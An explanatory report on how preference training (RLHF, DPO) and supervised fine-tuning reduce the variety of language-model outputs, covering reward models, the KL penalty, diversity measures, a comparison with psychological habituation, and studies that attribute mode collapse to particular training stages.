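# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward saturation and the loss of variety in language models

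## What is being asked, and how are preference-trained models made?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method did much to make chatbots usable, but it also seems to reduce variety, because models trained this way often give more uniform answers than the models they were built from.

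*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss of variety with an unnamed model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and gave the same one each time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" The joke is an acceptable answer, but there are many other coffee jokes, and a model trained on a large part of the web presumably had plenty of them in its training data. Researchers call this mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers when many acceptable ones exist. Zhang and colleagues attribute it largely to raters who favour familiar text.

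Another way to describe this comes from psychology. An animal that meets the same stimulus repeatedly responds to it less and less, which psychologists call habituation. Some people suspect that something similar happens in the model, and that its behaviour has become less varied because it has met the same kind of reward so many times. Whether the comparison holds depends on exactly what repeats and what fades, and we can't determine either from the five jokes alone. We also need to know how such a model is made.

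### From base model to reward model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write an answer, it draws one token, adds it to the text and draws again. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure as a chain of small decisions. The model therefore has a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Researchers write this distribution as π(y | x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. Each request draws a new answer from the distribution, so how much the answers vary depends on its shape.

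Preference-trained models start as base models, which have learned only to predict text. A base model continues a prompt and has no particular tendency to answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order, an online gambling law and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

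Developers begin to close that gap with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example answers that the model learns to imitate. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the standard account of the whole sequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, assembled some 13,000 training prompts for this stage, and ran the model through the examples 16 times. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that SFT copies desirable behaviour without any statement of what makes it desirable. For example, a model can learn from good summaries without anyone defining what a good summary is.

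In the next stage, developers try to infer that missing standard from people's choices. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so ranking is an efficient way to collect them. Two contractors gave the same verdict about 73% of the time, so a useful description of their preferences has to be probabilistic.

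The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward r, and turns the gap between two rewards into the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives answer 1 a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. The reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Training fits its outputs to the raters' choices as closely as possible by minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward of the answer the rater preferred and r_l is the reward of the answer that lost.

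This formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the predictions, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift the scale until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The reward model scores one prompt and one answer at a time, with no record of earlier answers. Unless someone retrains it, the mugged coffee gets the same score on its thousandth appearance as on its first.

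### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last stage, the InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model answers a prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle repeats with the next prompts.

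Left to itself, this procedure would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. A reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and past some point a rising score stops meaning better answers, a problem that goes by the name of over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues therefore charged the model for moving too far from where it started. In the general form that Zhang and colleagues give, training looks for the model π that maximises

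E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score over the prompts and over the answers that the model itself produces. The second is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all answers y

and then averaged over the prompts. It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly, and it grows as the trained model puts its probability on answers that π_ref makes unlikely. π_ref is the reference model, a fixed earlier model; for InstructGPT it was the model that came out of SFT. The weight β sets the price of departure, so a larger β means a stronger pull back. Ouyang and colleagues give over-optimisation as their reason for the penalty. They did not add it to protect variety, though it plainly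 bears on variety, since a model that stays close to a varied reference model cannot become very uniform.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shortens the last two stages by training the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO replaces r with β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), so an answer's reward is high when the trained model makes it more probable than the reference model does. Training on raters' choices therefore changes the probabilities of answers directly. Lambert describes DPO as a simpler way to solve the same optimisation problem as RLHF, and dates its real uptake to late 2023, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 showed that it worked in practice. "Preference training" here means RLHF, DPO and related methods.

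Much recent work is on another kind of reinforcement learning, in which the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Lambert counts this training on verifiable rewards as a separate stage, alongside SFT and preference training, and as the main area of innovation now. A current chatbot has usually been through all three stages, which makes it harder to attribute a change in its behaviour to any one of them.

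### Measuring how spread out the answers are

The standard measure of spread is entropy. For a set of possible outputs with probabilities p, it is −Σ p · log₂ p, in bits. If a model can produce only two coffee jokes, the mugging joke and one about cold brew, and outputs each half the time, its entropy is 1 bit. If it outputs the mugging joke nine times in ten, entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and if it outputs only that joke, entropy is zero.

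The same example shows how entropy and the KL penalty relate. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between the two jokes, and training moves the model to choosing one of them nine times in ten. The divergence is then 0.53 bits, which equals the entropy the model has lost. The two match only because the reference is even. If the reference model already favoured the mugging joke nine to one, a trained model could stay there with an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the KL penalty would be zero.

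However, entropy is calculated over distinct strings of text, so two phrasings of the mugging joke count as different outputs, and a model can have high entropy while telling only one joke. Output diversity is a broader term for how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or stance, and a model can lose one of these kinds of variety while keeping another.

### What habituation means in psychology

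Psychologists define habituation as a decline in a response that results from repeated stimulation and does not come from dulled senses or tired muscles. For example, a brief tone arouses a sleeping cat's brain activity, but with repetition the arousal gets shorter and finally disappears. The response returns after minutes or hours of silence. A strong, sudden stimulus of a different kind can also restore the response to the tone.

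Richard Thompson and William Spencer set out nine characteristics of habituation in 1966. According to their list, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces in part, the decline usually follows a negative exponential curve, steep at first and then levelling off. Rankin and colleagues (2009), in *Habituation revisited*, went over the list after a meeting of researchers in 2007, changed little of substance and added a tenth item on long-term habituation. The short version that Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, print contains the four signs that matter most for a comparison with language models:

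- The response declines as the stimulus repeats.
- It recovers, at least partly, when the stimulus stays away for a while.
- The decline is specific to the stimulus, so a different one still gets a response.
- A novel stimulus brings back the response to the old one, an effect called dishabituation.

Specificity and dishabituation are easy to confuse. Lancaster University's entry on habituation describes infants who look less and less at a display over eight trials, then look longer when a new display replaces it, and calls this recovery dishabituation. On the stricter list it would count as specificity, because the infants are looking at the new display. Dishabituation would require them to look longer at the old one again.

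A decline in response is not enough to show habituation. A rat that stops pressing a lever for water may have had enough water. Lloyd and colleagues recommend testing for specificity and dishabituation to rule this out, since changing the stimulus would not make the rat thirsty again. A language model whose answers have become duller has so far shown only something like the initial decline, which could have other causes.

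Lloyd and colleagues note that repeating a reward increases the behaviour that earned it (reinforcement), whereas repeating a stimulus decreases the response to it (habituation). RLHF looks like reinforcement, since answers that score well become more frequent, which makes it awkward to compare with habituation. Lloyd and colleagues argue that both processes run at once in animals, because rewards lose their effect with repetition. Their animals will work to switch on a light, but they slacken within a session even though a light, unlike food, cannot satisfy hunger. The closest equivalent in model training would be reward saturation, where the reward no longer distinguishes a model's answers, so training on them teaches little. The parallel is still loose, because the animal sees the light, whereas in ordinary RLHF the score never enters the text that the language model reads and acts only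 through the training algorithm's changes to the weights.

### Which repetition, and what fades

Lambert writes that users often get the model that results once reinforcement learning is complete and performance has levelled off. Systems normally don't use the reward model after that. Some generate several answers and use a reward model to pick one, but this doesn't change the language model. Its weights normally stay fixed too, so it can answer a million requests for coffee jokes without changing.

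"Repeated exposure" can therefore refer to separate things. One is the repeated updates made during training. Each update changes the model's weights, and in reinforcement learning each one depends on scores. If exposure to a reward flattens behaviour, that exposure happens during training.

The model's weights don't change between turns of a conversation, but its prompt grows to include the earlier requests and answers. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the model draws its answer to a fresh request from π(y | x), and its answer to a request for "another joke" on the fifth turn from π(y | x, h), where h is the conversation so far. The model may well behave differently on the fifth turn, but starting a new conversation would undo the difference unless the product carries over notes from earlier ones.

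Rounds of retraining repeat over a longer timescale. The weights change between rounds, and the reward can change too. Ouyang and colleagues describe how developers can collect new comparisons of the current best model's answers, use them to train a new reward model, and then train a new language model against that reward model. In their own project, most comparisons still came from the SFT models, but the prompts came mainly from people trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT.

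The five coffee jokes came from five separate requests. Each joke was sampled from the same distribution, and the model could not see the earlier ones, so the fifth cannot have been a reaction to the first four. The distribution had already narrowed before the first request.

The word "flat" also covers two complaints. A model is less varied when its answers to one prompt resemble each other more. It is less responsive when its answers change less as the prompt changes, or when they become weaker overall. One form of responsiveness is steerability, which is how reliably a model adopts a view or style when prompted to. Entropy at a fixed prompt measures variety but not responsiveness, which has to be measured by comparing the distributions of answers to different prompts.

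A model can have either variety or responsiveness without the other. A model that always tells the mugging joke about coffee, always tells one particular joke about tea, and switches to a limerick on request is responsive but has no variety. Another model might pick at random from a hundred jokes whatever the topic, which is plenty of variety but no responsiveness. Habituation, in the psychologists' sense, is a loss of responsiveness, as when the cat stops rousing to the tone. The model with the coffee joke answered the fifth request as fully as the first, so it did not show habituation. Evidence for habituation would have to be answers that weaken or stop following the prompt as something repeats, and that recover when the repetition stops.

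## How much less varied are preference-trained models?

Five identical coffee jokes are only an anecdote. To measure the loss of variety, researchers have to decide what counts as a difference between two answers, and different measures can give opposite results for the same pair of sentences.

### Counting different answers

Variety of wording is the easiest kind to compare. A distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of answers, divided by the total number of n-grams. If a model repeats itself word for word, the score falls towards zero. Like entropy, the score does not measure meaning.

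Embedding measures are meant to deal with that. A separate language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and gives similar lists to answers with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the answers are unrelated. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

Two answers on the same topic can have similar embeddings but take opposite sides. To detect such disagreement, some researchers use a model for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A set of answers scores higher the more contradictions it contains and lower the more often one answer follows from another, so the total can be negative.

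Measures of variety can disagree about which answers are more varied. Suppose a model answers a question about drinks with "Tea is better than coffee" and then, on a separate request, with "Coffee is better than tea". Only five of the ten words are distinct, so the pair scores 0.5 on the share of distinct words. Another model answers "Tea is better than coffee" and "I would rather drink tea", which scores 0.9 because nine of the ten words are distinct. The second pair is more varied in wording but less varied when judged by contradiction, because both answers express the same opinion. An embedding measure might rate both pairs low, since every answer is about preferring one of the same two drinks.

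None of these scores is easy to picture. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, has a friendlier unit, the effective number of different answers. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of n answers, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the table by n gives it eigenvalues λ that add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ · ln λ)

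Five copies of the mugging joke score 1, and five unrelated jokes score 5. Four copies and one unrelated joke score about 1.65, so the unrelated joke raises the score by less than 1. The score is only as good as its similarity measure, which the evaluator has to choose.

### Summaries before and after RLHF

The usual starting point is an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in 2023. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion weights, to summarise Reddit posts. One version had only SFT, on about 120,000 posts with their summaries. Another started from that one and added RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. The researchers then drew 16 summaries from each version for each of 500 posts.

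They used the measures to compare the 16 summaries of a single post (variety within a prompt) and to compare one summary of each post (variety across prompts). This is close to the distinction between variety and responsiveness.

Within a prompt, the RLHF version was much less varied than the SFT version in wording and in embeddings, while the contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference. Across prompts the gap was far smaller. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment on five sizes of OPT, an older family of base models, and the exact scores for the largest of them, with 6.7 billion weights, are striking:

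| Measure | Within a prompt: SFT | Within a prompt: RLHF | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical copies of one summary would have a distinct n-gram score of about 0.06, so the model, at 0.07, was writing nearly the same summary of a given post every time. By these measures, its summaries of different posts still varied as much as the SFT model's.

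Kirk and colleagues put more weight on the gap across prompts than this table suggests. They regard it as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF pulls answers to different inputs towards one style. The LLaMA results and the smaller OPT models show a small gap. At 125 million weights, OPT's embedding score across prompts was 0.63 after RLHF and 0.73 after SFT, but there was no gap at the largest OPT size.

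They also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 summaries and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. In the LLaMA experiment, this left variety across prompts in wording and embeddings at about the SFT level or slightly above it. Choosing answers by reward alone therefore does not produce the small gap there, and the further training seems to matter.

Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions, which is much closer to what a chatbot does, and saw no meaningful differences in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, failed to detect a difference. RLHF models also write longer answers, which distorts the comparison. That explanation is plausible, but the largest differences in the paper still come from a task where, as they point out, variety isn't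 very important.

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with the KL penalty β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. A stronger penalty gave *less* variety among outputs for the same prompt, and generally worse summaries too. This is odd, since a larger β should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. The runs with a strong penalty presumably didn't reach the optimum of the formula.

### Random numbers and poems

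Because Kirk and colleagues used SFT models as their baseline, their figures leave out any variety that SFT had already removed. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base model Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion weights, with four models made from it: three from the open Tülu 3 project (after SFT, after DPO, and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning) and Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

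Their simplest task was to ask for a random whole number from 0 to 10, in separate requests, until each model had given 1,500 usable answers. The base models gave 7 somewhat more often than other numbers. The trained models gave it much more often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. On a standard measure of distance from a uniform distribution, the trained models were about ten times further away than the base models, or more. The SFT model was the closest to uniform of the trained models. The 70-billion-parameter models were further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter ones, and this was true of the base models too.

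When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one answer instead of one per request, every model came closer to using all the numbers equally often, and some of the trained 70-billion-parameter models did better than their base model. But the trained models did this by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, and so did the base models' lists, while the trained models' lists most often contained none. So a model that gives 7 on almost every separate request can spread its numbers out, even too evenly, when it can see its earlier ones, whereas we'd expect a model that gets stuck through repetition to repeat them.

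Predictability also hurts performance in games. In hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place and an opponent with access to its probabilities searched the most likely one. An ideal player would escape about 85% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 75.5% of the time, the SFT model 53.1% and Llama-Instruct 31.0%. In rock-paper-scissors against a similar opponent, the base model lost 49.4% of rounds, the SFT model 47.7% and Llama-Instruct 67.1%, though the SFT model also won less often than the base model.

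West and Potts then tested four-line poems on everyday subjects. Each contest had 15 poems, five from each of three 70-billion-parameter models, and paid raters compared them in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant one, and raters preferred its poem overall in only one contest. Across the poems, preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Four contests is a small sample, and originality isn't the same as variety among one model's answers, but the results suggest why a reward built from people's preferences might not protect unusual writing.

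### Repetition in current chatbots

Most people never use a base model, so other researchers have compared finished systems with human writers or with one another. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NoveltyBench*, a test that uses hand-picked prompts and prompts from real users, all of which invite many different answers. They found that 20 leading models of early 2025 gave significantly less varied answers than human writers did. Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

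The scoring avoids some of the problems with word counts. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, the main score is calculated by sampling k answers to a prompt, grouping equivalent ones, and counting the groups. The benchmark's creators annotated 1,100 pairs of answers to define equivalence. Ten tellings of the mugging joke should therefore count as one answer, however much the wording varies. A companion score also accounts for quality, and is based on an imagined user who, after each answer, asks for another with some fixed probability.

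*NoveltyBench* does not show how much of the shortfall comes from preference training. A base model might also give less varied answers than a group of human writers, because the group brings many people's experiences to a prompt, while the model's answers all come from a single model.

Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. They wrote that the responses "form just two primary clusters", one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

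Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reviewed this evidence and rejected much of it. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses, and a weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The effective number of different comparisons, a measure like the Vendi score but calculated over labels, was 6.2. Much of that variety came from responses that offered several metaphors. Among the responses that committed to one, the effective number was only 1.9. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

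Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts, which is typically about 0.11. Almost any two answers to the same question will look similar by that comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with really different ideas, between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts to show how much similarity would be normal.

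The dispute seems to me to be more about how much models repeat themselves, and how to describe it, than about whether they do. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the metaphors are heavily concentrated. In the original team's data, a river appeared in 90.2% of responses, a higher share than in Schaeffer's. Neither team measured how much of this is due to preference training. Models trained on much the same web text could easily settle on the same river metaphor without it.

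### Image generators

Text-to-image systems trained with RLHF, where a reward model scores pictures, can also lose variety. Chen, Hu and colleagues report in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* that such systems often converge on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, for instance with one uniform style or with overexposure everywhere. They attribute this to biases in the reward model, which training exploits, and report that correcting the reward signal preserves variety. These image generators are diffusion models, which work quite differently from language models, so the parallel makes it less likely that the effect comes from writing text one token at a time.

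### Is the lost variety mostly lost error?

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are bad, as when Llama 3.1 drifted from George W. Bush to an online gambling law. Random strings of words would score as very varied on most of the measures above. Perhaps preference training has mainly removed mistakes, in which case the lost variety would not matter.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built a test around this objection. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which describes the input to a program and leaves the model free to decide what the program should do with it. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they produce identical outputs on all the tests, however different the code looks. The basic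 measure, effective semantic diversity, is then

number of different valid programs / number of programs sampled

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 are valid and 18 of those are distinct. Its score is 0.18, the fraction of all its programs that are both valid and distinct. A preference-trained model also writes 100 programs, of which 80 are valid and 40 of those are distinct, so it scores 0.40. The trained model's valid programs are more repetitive, since half of them are distinct compared with nine in ten for the base model. But it still produces more distinct valid programs in total, so it is the better choice for someone who wants many different working programs.

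Shypula and colleagues found roughly this with Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models at the base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages. The preference-trained models often scored as less varied on ordinary measures, but they had higher effective diversity than the SFT and base models, both in code and in a test with 100 creative writing prompts. In code, preference training reduced variety among valid answers but increased their number by enough to outweigh this.

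Two details of the scoring may distort the results. Shypula and colleagues compare programs in pairs to correct for sample size. They count a pair with one valid and one invalid program as fully different, which gives a model some credit for mixing working programs with broken ones. For the stories, GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity. If it favours the polished style that preference training produces, the scores will overstate the trained models' effective diversity.

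Even taken at face value, their result answers a different question from the one about narrowing. It shows that a user can get more usable variety from a trained model. It also shows that training narrows the range of acceptable answers, which is the part that a comparison with habituation would have to explain. (Work on the Olmo 3 models, which the next section takes up, separates lost errors from lost correct answers directly.)

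The random-number results are a simpler example of this. Every whole number from 0 to 10 is a correct answer, and West and Potts discarded the few responses that didn't follow the instructions. Removing errors therefore cannot explain why a model nearly always gives 7.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, turn this reasoning into a general definition. They keep only a model's valid answers, calculate the effective number of different ones, and divide by the number of valid answers that exist. A model that always answered 7 would score 1/11, or about 0.09, and one that gave every valid answer equally often would score 1. From results on 14 models, they conclude that models put too much probability on a few valid continuations and rank many other valid ones far down, among invalid ones. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly gives the same valid answer, Valparaíso,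 Chile, when asked to name a random city.

### More varied than people

The discussion so far assumes that the danger is too little variety, but a model that imitates people could also be too varied, depending on the people. Murthy and colleagues (2024), in *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, used human populations as the standard for conceptual diversity, meaning how differently individuals associate and organise ideas. West and Potts list this paper among studies of lost diversity in aligned models, and Shypula and colleagues group it with work finding that models may not reflect the full range of a human population.

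Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, find that models can be either less or more varied than people. They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people split evenly between two options, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.5. If a model picks one of the options 90% of the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The ratio of the model's probability to that of people, here 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64, is above 1 when the model is less varied than people and below 1 when it is more varied.

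Researchers tested four small chat models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, on three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning they had roughly one-third to two-thirds of the human variety. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was within about 10% of the human level on every survey. In programming tasks, where answers were compared by similarity of structure instead of exact agreement, both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied, with typical ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

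Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. On the surveys, all four came within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples and stayed there. But with too few examples, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. In the programming tasks too, training on human solutions moved both the overly uniform and the overly varied models towards the human level.

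Skobelev and colleagues added only SFT to models that had already been through their developers' training, so the experiment doesn't test preference training. It does undermine the idea that further training always makes a model less varied. The researchers also prove that the gap in agreement between a model and the people it imitates can be no larger than the square root of the KL divergence between them, so a model that imitates people closely enough has to match their variety. Preference training instead aims for answers that people prefer, which doesn't require the model to give each answer as often as people would.

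### Many attempts at one problem

Mathematics and programming offer another way to separate variety from error, because a checker can tell which attempts succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, what counts is how many problems the model can solve at all, even rarely.

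Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while a trained model has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained model scores 54% on average and the base model 5%. The base model overtakes it at k = 18, and by k = 100 it scores 99% while the trained model stays at 60%. Training has made the model much more reliable on six problems but unable to solve the other four.

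In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that their trained models did better than the base models with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. If that holds generally, training removes some correct approaches along with the errors.

This evidence is limited here for two reasons. The training used verifiable rewards, so the evidence is about reinforcement learning and only indirectly about human preferences. Also, with hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer, a model can sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, which favours whichever model's guesses vary more.

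### How large and how general is the effect?

The best-supported claim is that preference-trained models usually give less varied answers than the models they came from when people send the same prompt in separate requests, even among acceptable answers. There is much less evidence that answers to different prompts become alike. The size of the loss differs too much between tests to give as a single percentage. In summaries by the largest OPT model, variety within a prompt almost disappeared, while the same team detected no loss in its tests on general instructions.

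The effect has appeared in several families of language models and in image generators, so it is unlikely to result from one laboratory's training methods. It is not universal, though. A Qwen chat model can be more varied than people on one task and less varied on another. Much of the repetition that users notice in current chatbots also can't be compared with a base model's output, because developers of the leading closed systems generally don't release their base models. Outsiders can show that GPT-5.5 keeps choosing Valparaíso, for example, but they can't check which city it would have chosen before its preference training.

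## Which stage of training removes the variety?

A forum post of 2022 did much to spread the idea that RLHF causes mode collapse. A researcher at the AI company Conjecture had compared davinci, one of OpenAI's base models, with text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When the prompt asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer and that it was up to the individual to decide. (A commenter who reran the bare question found that only about 36% of replies started down this road, so the example was less extreme than it looked.)

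OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF, although the researcher, like many people, thought it had. OpenAI's documentation called it an InstructGPT model, and the InstructGPT paper is about RLHF. The researcher added a correction after several sources pointed out the mistake. Documentation from late November 2022 describes the method as SFT on answers written by people and on model-written answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model in the series, text-davinci-003, which came out after the post.

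Other researchers at Conjecture then tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003 and did not find the preference for 97. On another prompt for a random number, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models they compared. Over four such prompts, they found no consistent order in the models' entropy. They also had a theoretical reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from SFT, since RLHF usually includes a KL penalty and SFT usually doesn't. But in the InstructGPT recipe, the reference model for that penalty is the SFT model, so the penalty can't protect variety that SFT has already removed.

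Four prompts for random numbers are also not much evidence. One commenter objected that measuring entropy at a single token can miss repetition in whole answers. The same commenter found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer toward different kinds of poetry than its predecessor.

The correction shows that a model can collapse without any reinforcement learning. Human preferences may still have played a part, because raters chose which answers text-davinci-002 would imitate. OpenAI also wrote that it made such models by distillation, training them on the best answers from all its models. Some of the models that produced those answers may have been trained with RLHF.

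### Earlier measurements, stage by stage

To do better, researchers need models whose training they know, with a copy saved after each stage. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models in a controlled way and measured variety after each step of a typical pipeline. They separated how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token from how much its finished answers differ, two kinds of variety that the forum dispute had mixed up. SFT and the reward-based step affected the two differently, so the stage that looks responsible can depend on which kind a researcher measures.

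The stage that removes the variety can also depend on the task. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists earlier findings that seem to contradict one another. In creative tasks, O'Mahony and colleagues attributed the loss to the reward step, while another team found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories. In reasoning tasks, earlier work attributed the loss to SFT.

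*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that as SFT went on, models became more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but their pass@k over many attempts rapidly got worse. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not restore pass@k. Dang and colleagues attribute the early drop to the model's probability converging on a single line of reasoning and a single final answer for each question. If that answer is wrong, further attempts mostly repeat it.

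These teams used different models, data and tasks, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. Karouzos and colleagues suspected it was the data, which researchers had paid little attention to when comparing training methods.

### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 of these copies, or checkpoints, all with 7 billion weights. One is the base model, and the other 12 descend from it in three lines.

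The Think line produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples of such reasoning, all written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The DPO stage then used about 200,000 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed on about 105,000 prompts.

The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly. It goes through the same three stages, but its roughly 2.2 million SFT examples leave out the reasoning and come from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs. Its developers started training from the Think model as it stood after SFT, rather than from the base model.

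The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same 15 tasks, which included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. For most tasks they used about 500 prompts, and they drew 16 answers to each. They removed the written reasoning before measuring anything, so the results are about final answers only. Their main measure was embedding distance, and this is how it changed at each stage, as a share of the base model's average:

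| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, all of the net loss of variety occurred during SFT. DPO reduced variety slightly further, and reinforcement learning restored about the same amount, so the finished model was as varied as it had been after SFT. In the Instruct line, well over a third of the loss occurred after SFT, and most of that occurred during DPO.

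The 38% in the Instruct row does not show that variety recovered during training. The Think model had 38% of the base model's variety left after SFT, and the second round of SFT, which turned it into the Instruct model, raised this to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources is the likely reason, though they add that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. Further training also increased variety in some of the small chat models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on human answers.

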